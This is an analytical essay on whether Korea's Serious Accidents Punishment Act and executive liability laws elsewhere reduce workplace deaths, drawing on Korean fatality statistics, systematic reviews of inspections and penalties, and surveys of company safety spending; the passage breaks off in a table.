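Korea counts workplace deaths in two ways. The older count comes from compensation insurance and records a death in the year the authorities approve the claim, which may be later than the year of the accident. In 2022 the labour ministry began to publish a second count, which goes by the date of the accident. It covers deaths that occurred because an employer failed to meet its duties under the main safety statute, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Uptick in workplace fatalities wrongfoots Lee's 'war on industrial accidents'* (2025). This count of investigated deaths is closer to what the Act is meant to prevent, but the only figure from before 2022 is an unofficial total of 683 for 2021.

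The table combines the ministry's figures reported by Kim, Korea JoongAng Daily, Financial News (*Deaths from occupational accidents rose by 16 to 605 last year*, 2026) and NewsTomato (*3분기 산재 사망 첫 300명대…'역대 최저'*, 2026). "Larger" means workplaces with 50 or more employees and construction projects worth at least 5 billion won.

| Period | All investigated deaths | Construction | Manufacturing | Other industries | Larger workplaces | Smaller workplaces |
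|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 644 | 341 | 171 | 132 | 256 | 388 |
| 2023 | 598 | 303 | 170 | 125 | 244 | 354 |
| 2024 | 589 | 276 | 175 | 138 | 250 | 339 |
| 2025 | 605 | 286 | 158 | 161 | 254 | 351 |
| January–September 2025 | 457 | 210 | 119 | 128 | 182 | 275 |
| January–September 2026 | 366 | 150 | 132 | 84 | 143 | 223 |

Investigated deaths fell by 11% from 2021 to 2025, using an unofficial total for 2021. That is close to what the earlier trend would have produced. In Kang's figures, compensated deaths fell from 992 in 2014 to 828 in 2021, or about 2.5% a year, which would amount to a 10% fall over four years.

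The older count, of compensated deaths, looks worse. Financial News reports 872 in 2025, 5% more than in 2021. The count rose partly because the authorities approved more claims for "labour providers", people who work for a business without being its employees. Compensated deaths in this group rose by 36 in one year, to 137. The Act's first four years look like a moderate success or a slight failure depending on the count, and neither count shows a break from the earlier trend.

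The breakdown by workplace size gives the law's supporters less to cite. Larger workplaces had 256 deaths in the Act's first year and 254 in its fourth. The biggest improvement before 2026 was at smaller workplaces, where deaths fell by 34 in 2023, when the Act did not yet apply to them. Kim reported that Choi Tae-ho, a ministry official, cited this pattern when he declined to credit the Act with the fall in total deaths. The union federation had already dismissed similar comparisons as an attempt to mislead the public. Both had an interest in the answer, since the government wanted to give small businesses more time and the unions wanted the Act extended to them.

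Differences of this size are weak evidence for either side. At larger workplaces in 2023, deaths fell by 12 while the number of fatal accidents rose by nine. Nationwide, accidents that killed two or more people fell from 20 in 2022, with 53 deaths, to 13 in 2023, with 27 deaths. How many workers die when a floor collapses, for example, is often a matter of luck. Industries also differed, with deaths rising by seven at larger construction projects and falling by 15 at larger manufacturers.

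The Act's effect is most debated in construction, because the industry was shrinking in the years after it came into force. Building starts fell by about 24% in 2023 and another 6% in 2024, according to *A Construction Worker Didn't Come Home Again Today*, a report by the Korean business news site 비즈한국. Jung Jin-woo, a professor of safety engineering, told the site that deaths had not declined meaningfully after accounting for falling employment and fewer starts.

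The employment figures don't support this. The number of construction workers fell by only 0.4% in 2023 and 2.3% in 2024, while investigated deaths fell by 19% over the two years. The rate therefore fell from about 16.1 deaths per 100,000 construction workers in 2022 to 13.4 in 2024. Starts are a less direct measure of exposure than headcount, since a project that began in 2022 may still have workers on site in 2024. But headcount can also mislead if each person works fewer days or moves to less dangerous stages of the job, so the slump could still explain part of the improvement.

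Even if construction did become safer, the Act was not necessarily the reason. The head of a construction research institute told 비즈한국 that its effect was clear, because main contractors began to spend time and money on site safety once their executives faced punishment. But the entire 2023 decrease came from projects worth less than 5 billion won, which the Act did not cover. The number of accident victims at the ten largest builders also reached a five-year high in 2024, as 비즈한국 reported in *Last year, accident victims at top 10 construction firms reached a 5-year high*. That count may have risen partly because companies reported a larger share of their injuries. Many Korean workplaces avoid reporting them, according to *Association between the safety climate and occupational injury in the Korean working population*.

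### Why small workplaces may have improved

In August 2025 the National Assembly Research Service, which advises Korea's parliament, published its own assessment. Its director said the number of accident victims was still rising and that deaths had fallen significantly only at workplaces with 5 to 49 employees, according to Asia Business Daily's *Director Lee*. He blamed slow investigations and light penalties.

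This result is strange for a deterrent, which in theory should work best at the largest companies. Those companies had also been subject to the Act for two years longer. The fall may have had little to do with the Act, since smaller workplaces made much of their progress in 2023. The government had been promoting risk assessment, in which a workplace lists its hazards and decides how to control them. Kim reports that the share of workplaces carrying out these assessments rose from 33.8% in 2019 to 71.8% in 2023.

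It's also possible that the Act works best at small businesses. The owner of a 30-person factory can see an unguarded press and have it fixed the same day, while the head of a conglomerate has to act through several layers of managers. The owner may also have taken few safety measures before, so simple ones could make a large difference. If so, deaths should have fallen when coverage reached small businesses in January 2024, or shortly before.

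The official figures allow a crude test. From 2023 to 2024, deaths fell by 15 at smaller workplaces and rose by six at larger ones, which the Act already covered. The difference-in-differences is 21 fewer deaths, which is consistent with the Act reducing deaths, but with counts of this size chance alone could produce a difference of about 68 in either direction. In 2025, deaths rose by 12 at smaller workplaces and by four at larger ones, which cancels some of the gain.

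Workplaces with fewer than five employees make a more durable comparison group, because the Act permanently exempts private businesses of that size. Financial News reports that deaths at these workplaces rose by 22 in 2025, to 174. By subtraction, deaths at workplaces with 5 to 49 employees fell by ten, to 177. One would expect this pattern if the Act protected workers in the newly covered group. But the ministry's smallest category also includes building sites worth less than 500 million won, and some of these belong to companies with enough employees to be covered by the Act. According to figures in Korea JoongAng Daily, 91 of the category's 137 deaths in the first nine months of 2025 occurred at building sites of this size. The rise of 22 may therefore be due more to small building jobs than to exemption from the law.

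The first phase of the Act excluded workplaces with fewer than 50 employees. These made up 539 of the 671 workplaces that had serious accidents in 2020, according to Asia Business Daily's *80% of Companies with Major Accidents Last Year Applied Legal Grace Period*. If the Act had prevented a fifth of such accidents at every workplace it covered, the national number would have fallen by only 4%. The unchanged national total in 2022 and 2023 is therefore weak evidence against the Act, and the flat figures for larger workplaces are stronger evidence.

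### The sharp fall in 2026

Deaths then fell faster than at any time since the ministry began the new count. In the first nine months of 2026 there were 366, a fifth fewer than a year earlier. That drop of 91 is hard to attribute to chance, which could easily explain a difference of 50 between two such totals. Most of it came in the third quarter, when deaths fell from 170 to 113. The fall in the first half, from 287 to 253, could have been luck.

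The most obvious cause is a government campaign. President Lee Jae Myung declared a "war on industrial accidents" in 2025, and after repeated deaths at the builder POSCO E&C he said such deaths could, in the harshest terms, amount to murder by wilful neglect. The government's plan, *노동안전 종합대책* (2025), published that September, combined help for neglected workplaces with new penalties. Financial News reports that by March 2026 the ministry was planning to closely supervise 23,000 small workplaces in high-risk industries, run regular patrols, recruit 1,000 safety wardens from the private sector and pay members of the public who reported hazards.

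Deaths did not fall at first under the campaign, with 148 in the last quarter of 2025 against 146 a year earlier. The early gains in 2026 came where the ministry had said it would concentrate. Asia Business Daily's *253 Workers Died in Industrial Accidents in the First Half* (2026) reports that first-half deaths fell by 24% at workplaces with fewer than five employees, from 88 to 67, and by less than 4% at larger workplaces. Fatal falls, a leading cause of death on building sites, decreased from 129 to 84.

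A slump in construction is a less convincing explanation this time. The ministry pointed out that the number of building sites had risen from 900,000 to 1.03 million. That is a rough measure of activity, since a roof repair counts as much as a tower block, and hours worked would be a better one. But deaths also fell by 34% in industries other than construction and manufacturing, which less building work could not have caused. Asia Business Daily reports that the ministry credited inspections and greater effort on site for the improvement.

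Manufacturing was the exception, with 13 more deaths than in the same months of 2025. A fire at a Daejeon factory killed 14 people in March, and an explosion at a Hanwha Aerospace plant killed five in June. Without those two accidents, the industry's death toll would have been lower than the year before. Its number of fatal accidents fell by two even with them included. Such disasters are so rare that a yearly count is weak evidence of whether companies have become better at preventing them.

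The fall fits a cause that reached businesses of every size at about the same time, such as the campaign, better than a delayed effect of the Act, which covered larger workplaces two years before smaller ones. The Act could have had a delayed effect, because executives may need to see colleagues in court before they believe in the threat, and safety systems take time to build. But that effect should have appeared first at the larger workplaces, which had been covered for four years. Deaths there barely changed until the middle of 2026, then halved in the third quarter, from 71 to 36. Over the nine months as a whole, deaths fell by 21% at larger workplaces and 19% at smaller ones.

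The late drop at larger workplaces may have another cause. On 1 October 2026, parliament approved fines of up to 5% of operating profit for employers whose safety breaches kill three or more workers within a year, as 김 (2026) reported in *'영업익 5% 과징금' 산안법 본회의 통과⋯반복 산재엔 '등록 말소'*. The fines do not start until late April 2027, according to 이 (2026) in *1년간 3인 이상 사망 사업장에 영업이익 5% 과징금…내년 4월 시행*, so no company had paid one by September. But the government had announced the proposal a year earlier, which gave large companies with several deaths a year good reason to prepare. If so, the prospect of a fine on the company may have reduced deaths at larger workplaces after four years of executive liability had not. One quarter's figures cannot establish that, and the Act may also have helped, because an inspector's warning carries more weight when ignoring it could later become evidence against the chief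 executive.

### Australia's staggered adoption

Australian commentators have drawn confident conclusions from weaker evidence. Austin, in *Stiff penalties for workplace deaths are doing their job*, argues that company directors now understand their legal risk and that the figures suggest they are taking precautions. The rate of workplace deaths did fall, from more than 28 per million workers in 2007 to 13.8 in 2022, according to Austin's figures, which are drawn from Safe Work Australia's data.

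Most of that fall came too early for industrial manslaughter laws to have caused it. The rate had already dropped to 16.7 by 2013, four years before Queensland passed its law. It fell by about 40% in the six years to 2013 and by only 17% in the nine years after that. The rate was also falling quickly before most of the country began adopting the officers' due diligence duty in 2011, and more slowly once the duty was established. This slowdown doesn't prove that either law failed, because the easiest improvements may have come first, but it doesn't support the claim that they worked.

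The most recent figures also count against Austin, who describes a steady decline since 2022. With 15.4 million workers, the 222 deaths that ACTU reported for 2025 come to about 14.4 per million, slightly more than in 2022. Austin's other measure, construction deaths per A$100 billion of building work, rose from 6.7 in 2013 to 13.7 in 2020 and then fell to six in 2025, though Austin warns that the low 2025 number for construction might be revised. This ratio falls when building becomes more expensive, unless it is adjusted for inflation, and it varies too widely for a two-year improvement to mean much.

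The Australian government took the opposite view in 2018, when it responded to a Senate committee that wanted a national industrial manslaughter offence. According to *National industrial manslaughter offence likely?* (Withycombe-Taperell and Williams, 2019), the government said that nobody had been prosecuted under the Australian Capital Territory's much older law and that there was no evidence it had reduced deaths.

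The territory is far too small to provide such evidence. At the national death rate of 2007, its 200,000 workers would suffer about six deaths a year. A law that prevented a fifth of them would save about one life a year, and researchers would need nearly 30 years of data before the law and another 30 after it to distinguish that effect from chance. The government's statement was accurate, but it would have been accurate even if the law had worked. Safe Work Australia's similar advice to ministers in 2019 has the same limitation.

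Comparing the larger states would be more informative. Queensland introduced its offence in 2017, Victoria in 2020 and New South Wales in 2024. A researcher could compare Queensland with New South Wales over the seven years between their laws, and use the later adopters to check the result. No such study appears to have been published. If Queensland had 40 deaths a year and New South Wales 60, a study covering the five years before and after Queensland's law would usually not find a statistically significant effect, even if Queensland's underlying death rate fell by a fifth. Adding other states would help, but the pandemic changed working life in the middle of the period and affected some states much more than others.

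Spillover also complicates comparisons between states. A national builder is unlikely to have a laxer scaffolding standard in Sydney than in Brisbane, so Queensland's law could make workers in New South Wales safer too, leaving no difference between the states. The threat of prosecution was also slight for most of the period. Roth counted only four successful industrial manslaughter prosecutions across the country between 2017 and the start of 2024. A null result from these years would mostly reflect how seldom prosecutors used the laws, and regular prosecution could have quite a different effect.

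### Britain and Canada

The British and Canadian laws have longer records, but these are harder to interpret because neither country left a group of businesses outside the law for comparison. British workplace deaths had been falling for decades when the corporate manslaughter statute took effect in April 2008, and the financial crisis then reduced construction, one of the most dangerous industries. A simple before-and-after comparison would mix the statute's effect with those of the long-term decline and the recession. Section 37, which does apply to directors, was introduced in 1974 as part of a complete overhaul of British safety law, so its separate effect probably can't be measured.

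Canada's Westray amendments do threaten individuals with prison, but they changed the federal criminal code, so they took effect in every province on the same day in 2004, leaving no province without them for comparison. The usual national totals of workplace deaths come from provincial compensation boards and include many deaths from diseases such as mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos can cause decades after exposure. A law that took effect in 2004 could not have prevented the mesothelioma deaths of 2010. A useful study would have to separate accidents from disease and compare provinces where police and prosecutors used the new offence with provinces where they did not. It would also have to account for the possibility that prosecutors act most often where deaths are already rising, which would make prosecution look harmful even if it saved lives.

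## Pooled studies of inspections, fines and criminal penalties

Evaluations of a single law are usually too imprecise to distinguish a modest effect from none. A systematic review tries to address this by bringing many studies together. Reviewers decide in advance which kinds of study to accept, search databases for them, judge how reliable each one is and summarise the results. In a meta-analysis, they also calculate an average effect, giving more weight to the more precise studies.

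Pooling studies can make estimates much more precise. A single study of Korea's Act might measure its effect on deaths only to within about 12 percentage points either way. Combining nine equally precise studies of different laws could narrow that margin to four points, enough to detect a 10% fall in deaths. This assumes that the laws have similar effects and that the studies' errors are unrelated. If all nine studies share a bias, the pooled estimate will have it too, and the narrower margin will make that estimate look more reliable than it is.

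Fewer than nine good studies of executive liability are available to pool, and reviewers have mostly worked with research on inspections and fines. That research is only indirect evidence about the effects of prison.

### Inspections with and without penalties

Tompa, Kalcevich and colleagues (2016), in *A systematic literature review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety regulatory enforcement*, came to the most favourable conclusion about penalties. They selected 43 studies from 11,947 references found in 13 databases. They graded the evidence on each question by the number, quality and consistency of the studies, and did not calculate an average effect. They found strong evidence that inspections resulting in a penalty reduce injuries or improve compliance, according to Safety+Health's *Government inspections and fines lead to safer workplaces, researchers claim*. Inspections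 without penalties did not reduce injuries, according to a summary by AWCBC, the association of Canada's workers' compensation boards.

Cam Mustard, the president of the institute that ran the review, said it confirmed that specific deterrence, meaning inspections with penalties, was "much more effective" than general deterrence, meaning the possibility of an inspection. Comparing inspections with and without penalties can't establish this, because both are forms of specific deterrence. General deterrence is also harder to detect, because the uninspected workplaces that researchers use for comparison face the threat of inspection too. An earlier review led by Tompa, *Systematic review of the prevention incentives of insurance and regulatory mechanisms*, found only limited or mixed evidence of general deterrence, but this doesn't show that general deterrence is ineffective.

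Workplaces that receive penalties also differ from those that don't. Inspectors found a problem to fix at the penalised workplaces, whereas the others may already have been safe. Inspectors often visit after a bad year. A factory that averages four injuries a year might have eight by chance, be inspected and fined, and return to four without having changed anything. Comparing only the injuries before and after the fine would make it look as if the fine had halved them.

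Cochrane, an organisation best known for its reviews of medical treatments, had much the same research to draw on but was more cautious. Its review, *Inspections to prevent occupational diseases and injuries* (2013), covers 23 studies, of which 17 measured effects and six reported the opinions of workers or employers. Fourteen of the 17 came from the United States, according to Public Health Law Research.

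Two of the studies were randomised trials, covering 1,414 workplaces in total. Random selection avoids the bias that arises when workplaces are inspected after an unusually bad year. After one year, inspected and uninspected workplaces had similar injury rates in one trial and similar levels of physical overload in the other. Two longer studies found improvements. One followed workplaces for more than three years and found 23% fewer injuries after inspections, and the other found a substantial fall in accidents. Inspections may take more than a year to have an effect, since it takes time to replace machinery or redesign a loading bay. But neither of the longer studies was randomised, so their weaker methods could also explain the difference.

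The evidence on penalties was even more limited. In small firms, inspections with citations or larger penalties seemed to reduce injuries or improve compliance in the short term but not in the medium term. The Cochrane review described the effect of fines as uncertain and rated the evidence as a whole as low or very low quality.

*Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health and safety* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) gives the newest pooled estimate. Across 12 studies, the risk of injury was 25% lower at inspected workplaces (95% confidence interval 3% to 43%). The two most recent studies alone gave a reduction of 11%. Chance could explain less than 1% of the variation in results. The rest came from differences between inspection systems or in how researchers studied them, so 25% is a poor forecast for any particular country.

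Only three of those 12 studies looked specifically at inspections with penalties. Elsewhere in their review, Schubert and colleagues describe research in which high penalties improved safety and low ones did not. But they also cite an American study in which lower death rates were associated with inspections and advisory visits, not with higher average penalties.

Two other American findings in the review are more relevant to executives. In one study, inspecting one of a company's sites did not necessarily make its other sites safer. In another, companies caught breaking the rules in one state later committed fewer violations there but more in other states. Both results suggest local managers respond to enforcement more than head offices do. This supports the case for executive liability, which puts pressure on the person with authority over every site, but neither study tested whether that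 pressure works.

### Why the reviewers disagree

The same studies can count as "strong" evidence in Tompa's review and "low quality" evidence in Cochrane's. Tompa's grade depends largely on whether enough reasonably good studies agree. Cochrane's reviewers also marked studies down if something other than the inspection could explain the result. For example, ten studies of factories fined after a bad year might all link the fines to fewer injuries and all be wrong, because injuries tend to fall after an unusually bad year anyway.

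The rules about which studies to accept matter at least as much. For *Occupational health and safety regulatory interventions to improve the work environment*, Bondebjerg, Filges and colleagues (2023) screened about 100,000 references and accepted 28 completed studies of effects, only two of which tested sanctions. They also rejected the 2007 and 2016 reviews led by Tompa, even though Tompa was on their team. The 2007 review only described its evidence in words. The 2016 review counted studies for and against without calculating an average, and included before-and-after studies of inspections that had no comparison group.

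Bondebjerg and colleagues also excluded several well-known American studies of penalties, because the same factory could belong to the inspected group in some years and the comparison group in others. For example, a factory might count as inspected for three years after a visit. If the machine guards it installed still work in the fourth year, the comparison group includes a factory that the inspection made safer, and the inspection will seem less effective than it was. This problem is a good reason to distrust the size of the estimates, but a weaker reason to think that penalties don't work. Four of the 12 studies in Schubert's average come from researchers whose method Bondebjerg's team rejected.

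Reviewers also count different outcomes. Tompa's and Bondebjerg's teams both accepted better compliance as a success, along with fewer injuries, but Bondebjerg's team excluded studies that measured injuries by compensation claims. Compliance is easier to improve than safety. Workers in the interview studies that Cochrane reviewed doubted that inspections worked, partly because employers could fix violations temporarily to mislead the inspector.

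### Punishment for corporate crime in general

Reviews of workplace safety contain little about criminal punishment, so researchers have also looked at other kinds of corporate crime. The largest such review is *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), carried out for the Campbell Collaboration, which does for social policy roughly what Cochrane does for medicine. It includes 159 effects calculated from studies of pollution, fraud, price-fixing and other offences, of which 11 (about 7%) concerned workplace safety.

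The table gives some of their averages as correlations. A positive number means less offending where enforcement was stronger, and a correlation of 0.1 means enforcement accounts for about 1% of the variation in offending.

| Type of enforcement | Whose offending | Results pooled | Average correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws | Geographic areas | 3 | 0.30 | −0.21 to 0.81 |
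| Punishment | Individuals | 11 | 0.03 | −0.08 to 0.14 |
| Punishment | Companies | 10 | 0.08 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
| Regulatory policy, such as inspections | Individuals | 2 | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.19 |
| Regulatory policy, such as inspections | Companies | 18 | −0.06 | −0.18 to 0.06 |
| Several types combined | Individuals | 5 | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.19 |
| Several types combined | Companies | 6 | 0.11 | 0.01 to 0.22 |

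Across the whole review, 16 of 25 averages pointed towards deterrence, but only four were statistically significant. None of the averages for punishment was significant. Combined enforcement had a significant effect on both individuals and companies.

Four of the same researchers later pooled 80 effects from 58 studies in *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016). Of the single approaches, only regulatory policy significantly reduced offending by companies, and not in every type of study. Combined approaches again reduced offending significantly and consistently, among both individuals and companies. The researchers recommended a mixture of measures, including regular inspections with some cooperation or education.

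For companies, the average correlation was 0.11 for combined enforcement and 0.08 for punishment alone. Only one of these is statistically significant, but the difference between them is far too small to show that combining measures works better. The "combined" category is also misleading, because Simpson and colleagues used it for studies that merged several kinds of enforcement into one score, for example by adding together people's answers about the likelihood of prosecution and of inspection. Such studies don't compare companies that face both threats with companies that face only one.

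Some of the averages also depend on very few sources. In a separate group of five results on punishment and companies, four pointed towards more offending. The average pointed towards less offending only because of a very large effect from a 1997 report by the US Environmental Protection Agency on the accomplishments of its own enforcement programme.

Gray and Scholz (1993) studied American factories and concluded that inspections with penalties reduced injuries. But Simpson and colleagues used a simple correlation from the same study, which linked punishment with worse results. Inspectors punish dangerous factories more often than safe ones, so penalties and injuries can be correlated even when the penalties work. The averages in the table do not include this study, but half of the ten results on punishment and companies were also simple correlations.

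Other biases make punishment look more effective than it is. Simpson's team generally found stronger deterrence in older studies, in studies without experiments or statistical controls, and in studies that relied on self-reports. Many of the results for individuals came from surveys or laboratory experiments, where promising to behave well may be easier than doing so as a manager facing a deadline.

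A planned update to the Campbell review might have settled some of this, but no results appear to have been published. In *Protocol for corporate crime deterrence*, Schell-Busey, Rorie and Simpson (2020) planned to add studies published from 2012 to 2018 and to report by August 2021. They also planned to examine at what stage of the legal process deterrence occurs, which matters if executives fear the investigation more than the sentence.

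### Publicity without prison

One American study shows that general deterrence can be strong even when nobody faces prison. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal safety regulator, began issuing press releases about most workplaces that received large fines. The threshold was $40,000 in seven of its ten regions and $45,000 in the others. OSHA sent the releases, which described the violations, to local newspapers and the trade press. It did not announce the thresholds.

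*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used these thresholds to separate the effect of publicity from that of the fine. A workplace fined $41,000 is likely to resemble one fined $39,000, but OSHA would normally publicise only the larger fine. If other employers near the first workplace improve more than those near the second, publicity is the likely reason. This method, called regression discontinuity, avoids the main weakness of most studies of penalties, which is that the punished workplaces were more dangerous from the start.

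Johnson found that publicity led other workplaces to comply better and have fewer injuries. In Johnson's 2017 draft, inspectors found 1.7 fewer violations after a press release at workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres, a decrease of 73%. Inspections prompted by a death or another very serious accident also became less common. By comparison, earlier research had found that an inspection reduced later violations at the same workplace by 28% to 48%.

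In the published version, Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. The draft gave a deliberately cautious minimum of 40. The number depends on the assumptions, but even 40 inspections cost far more than a press release.

This is hard to reconcile with Mustard's view that general deterrence is weak. OSHA and its state counterparts inspected less than 1% of workplaces in 2016, so an employer might go decades without a visit and hardly think about the risk. A local newspaper story about a similar business nearby makes the risk much easier to imagine.

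But fear of the inspector may not be the main reason. In the 2017 draft, workplaces improved substantially where unions were strong and not at all where they were weak. If a press release had just convinced managers that OSHA was becoming stricter, they should have reacted in both places. Johnson concluded that employers were trying to avoid trouble with their workers, who could use bad publicity to demand safer conditions or higher pay. The effect may therefore be smaller where unions and local newspapers have declined, according to a research summary by the American Economic Association.

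The result also complicates the case for executive liability. The trial of a chief executive attracts far more attention than an ordinary fine, so other companies might improve afterwards because of the publicity rather than because their own executives feared prison. To separate the two effects, a researcher would have to compare the trial with an equally publicised case against a company. If publicity causes most of the improvement, a government could get much of the benefit by publicising fines.

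### How much of the evidence concerns prison

Almost none of the pooled research tests prison for executives. Cochrane's reviewers looked for studies of prosecution and found none they could use. Bondebjerg and colleagues defined sanctions as measures such as fines, orders to comply and enforceable undertakings (binding promises to a regulator). Schubert's average is for inspections. The Campbell review grouped prison with fines, prosecutions and guilty verdicts, and did not estimate its effect separately. The studies in that group that are recognisably about workplace accidents evaluated safety regulators in the United States and Quebec, not prosecutions of executives.

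The closest test in the Campbell review is a study by Weisburd, Waring and Chayet (1995), who compared white-collar offenders sent to prison with similar offenders who were not. Simpson and colleagues calculated that those sent to prison reoffended very slightly more, a difference well within what chance could produce. However, the study tested specific deterrence, meaning whether punishment deters the person punished, among people already convicted of crimes such as fraud. It is a poor guide to whether the possibility of prison would make a chief executive who has never broken the law spend more on safety.

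The weak results for punishment are therefore not good evidence that executive liability fails. The better results for penalties after inspections don't show that it works either, because a fine can follow an inspection within weeks, while a prison sentence usually comes long after a death, if at all.

The evidence gives governments a reason to put inspections first. Several studies have found fewer injuries after inspections, whereas the case for executive liability still rests mostly on theory, and national comparisons have found no clear effect. Korea's experience also supports putting inspections first, since deaths fell fastest during the inspection campaign of 2025–2026.

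Governments can also combine inspections with executive liability. Liability might make inspections more effective by giving a chief executive more reason to act on a warning and to check whether the company's other sites have the same fault. None of these reviews tested that combination. Researchers could test it in Korea, where inspectors visit both businesses that the Act covers and exempt ones with fewer than five employees. They could compare how much injuries fell after inspections in businesses just above and just below that size. The labour ministry could make the test much stronger by choosing at random which of these businesses to inspect first.

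## What companies spent and reorganised

Most Korean companies that answered employers' surveys say they have spent more on safety and added safety staff since the Serious Accidents Punishment Act. It is much less clear how much of this made work less dangerous. Most of the figures come from business groups that want the Act weakened, and their surveys were not designed to separate its effect from that of other pressures on companies.

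### Budgets and staff

The Korea Employers Federation, the main employers' lobby, surveyed 367 companies with at least 50 employees in April 2022. About 71% had bigger safety budgets than before the law, and about a quarter of those had at least doubled them, according to Choi Dae-yeol's *70% of Budgets Increased for Serious Accident Prevention Law*. The federation surveyed 202 companies around the start of 2025, and 72% reported bigger budgets than in 2021 and 63% reported more safety staff, according to Asia Economy's *8 out of 10 Domestic Companies Say "Amend the Serious Accident Punishment Act"*.

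| Employees | Companies that had raised budgets, 2022 survey | Average increase in safety staff, 2025 survey | Average increase in budget, 2025 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or more | 84% | 52.9 people | 62.8 billion won |
| 300–999 | 78% | Not reported | Under 1 billion won |
| 50–299 | 67% | Not reported | Under 1 billion won |
| Under 50 | Not surveyed | 1.9 people | Under 1 billion won |

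A few very large companies may account for much of the 62.8 billion won. The builder Hyundai E&C alone spent 298.5 billion won on safety in 2025. New staff can account for only a small part of the average increase, since 53 people would cost 5.3 billion won even at a generous 100 million won each.

In the 2022 survey, 45.9% of companies said they spent the extra money on repairing dangerous equipment and buying protective gear, and 40.5% said they spent it on safety departments and staff. The Korean Confederation of Trade Unions (민주노총) objected that percentage increases hid the amounts spent, since a company that raised its budget from 1 million won to 1.4 million could report a 40% increase. It also pointed out that only 7.7% of companies had put the increase into contractors' safety. This is the most damaging figure in the survey, because contractors' deaths were a large part of the reason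 for the Act.

The employers' federation has an interest in reporting both high spending and poor results, because high spending makes its members look responsible and poor results make the Act look wasteful. Its spending figures may therefore be too high, and its members' doubts about whether the spending works also deserve some scepticism.

Another business group, the Korea Industrial Alliance Forum, got a less favourable result from a survey of 295 companies in May 2022. Yoo's *Half of Companies See Minimal Safety Benefits from Serious Accident Act* reports that 57.7% said their safety activities had not changed or had decreased. But 77.9% of the same companies said they had strengthened safety training. Both figures can be right only if many companies cut other safety activities or did not count training as one, so the survey is poor evidence for either claim.

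Choi Seoyoon's *One Year Since Implementation* reports that the share of companies with dedicated safety staff rose from 31.6% to 66.9% between the Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry's surveys in 2022 and early 2023. However, the first survey covered 930 companies, while the second covered a different group of 290 that had attended a webinar on how to respond to the Act.

The companies in the second survey were also unusually large. The chamber's published percentages imply that 149 had 300 or more employees, 121 had 50 to 299, and only 20 had fewer than 50. The shares with dedicated staff were 83.9%, 55.4% and 10% respectively. If the three size groups had been equal in number, the overall share would have been about 50% instead of 66.9%. There is little sign of an increase among the largest companies, since about 87% already had dedicated staff or a department in the first survey (The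 Korea Times, 2022).

Evidence from the unions' side makes it harder to dismiss the changes as employers' publicity. *중대재해처벌법 효과성 연구* (이승우 and 박현아, 2025), a study for the research institute of 민주노총, a union federation that campaigned for the Act, surveyed 160 union-side safety representatives and 205 management-side safety staff. About 44% of each group said the Act had helped improve safety management, while 12.5% of the union side and 16.6% of the management side disagreed. Many in both groups took neither view. The management-side staff did not share the federation's loyalty to the Act.

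The timing suggests that the Act caused some of the increase. Choi and Hwang reported in *Companies Busy 'Expanding Safety Organizations' Ahead of Serious Accident Punishment Act Enforcement* that, two months before the Act took effect, the steelmaker Dongkuk had expanded its safety staff by 40% and Hyundai Heavy Industries by 20%. Later increases are harder to attribute to the fear of prison, because other rules also require safety staff. A separate rule requires employers with 50 or more workers to appoint safety managers, and the government plans to extend it to workplaces with 20 or more in manufacturing and four other industries, as 김 (2026) reported in *산업안전관리자 선임 기준 상시근로자 50명→20명 추진*.

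The largest companies report by far the biggest spending increases, yet investigated deaths at larger workplaces were almost the same in 2025 as in 2022. Companies may have made their most useful changes in 2021, before that count began, and deaths might have risen without the extra money. Even so, if the spending had removed many of the hazards that were killing people, deaths would probably have fallen.

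### Safety chiefs and the attention of executives

Companies also changed who was in charge of safety. When the Act took effect, eight of the ten largest builders had a chief safety officer, as Park (2022) reported in The Korea Times. The steelmaker POSCO put the head of its safety and environment division on its board in March 2022, according to Asia Economy.

Most of the ten builders also planned to stop work nationwide on the day the Act came into force. A stoppage prevents accidents while it lasts, but workers then return to the same scaffolding. Unless the builders used the time to make repairs, stopping work mainly reduced each builder's chance of being the first company that prosecutors investigated.

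How much a chief safety officer improves safety depends on whether the officer has a budget and the power to stop work when a project manager objects. Investigators have tended to see the appointment as an attempt to protect the chief executive, according to Asia Economy's *KCCI Proposes Step-by-Step Response Measures for Major Industrial Accidents*.

Choi Myeong-ki, a professor who advises on industrial sites, told 비즈한국 that companies had the required people and departments on paper but that these did not work properly on construction sites. *수조원 공사 수행하지만…안전인력은 고작 40명* (송, 2026) contrasts construction work worth trillions of won with a safety staff of just 40.

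The five workplaces that 이승우 and 박현아 studied in depth looked better. Their safety departments had gained staff and authority, and managers had improved equipment and their dealings with contractors. But the pace of work had barely changed, and unions had little part in planning the new systems, even where they had long been active in safety. In the wider survey, both sides gave poor ratings to workers' power to stop dangerous work and to progress on workload and working conditions. Changes in these areas reduce a company's output, and a safety chief who can't order them will struggle to prevent many deaths.

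Executives seem to pay more attention to safety. In the 2022 employers' survey, 69% of companies said that management's interest in safety had increased significantly. At the builder Samsung C&T, executives visited sites more than 30 times in the first quarter of 2025, according to Asia Economy's *Samsung, Hyundai, Daewoo, and GS Construction Strengthen Safety Management*. The government was offering extra points in public tenders to builders whose chief executives inspected sites, so fear of prosecution was not the only reason to visit. A visit can also be little more than publicity, but it is useful if the executive learns that a deadline is unsafe and changes it.

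Self-reports about attention would be even harder to trust in Australia and New Zealand, where officers have a personal duty of due diligence. A director there who admits that the board rarely discusses safety comes close to admitting an offence. Low response rates can add to the problem. Suppose half of 2,000 boards review safety every month, and 20% of those boards answer a survey but only 10% of the others do. Of the 300 replies, 67% would report monthly reviews, although the true figure is 50%.

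### Telling prevention from paperwork

One way to classify a safety expense is to ask whether the company would have any reason to pay for it if no court could see it. The company would still have reason to buy a guardrail, which stops people from falling whether or not anyone documents it, but not a legal opinion on the chief executive's liability. Many expenses are less clear-cut, and the company would have reason to pay for them only if they change how people work.

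The table applies this to the changes companies reported in 2022. The first two rows come from the employers' federation and the rest from the industry forum, so percentages from the two sources are not comparable with each other.

| Reported change | Companies | Does it reduce danger? |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment repairs and protective gear | 45.9% | Usually |
| Safety departments and staff | 40.5% | If the staff can spend money and stop work |
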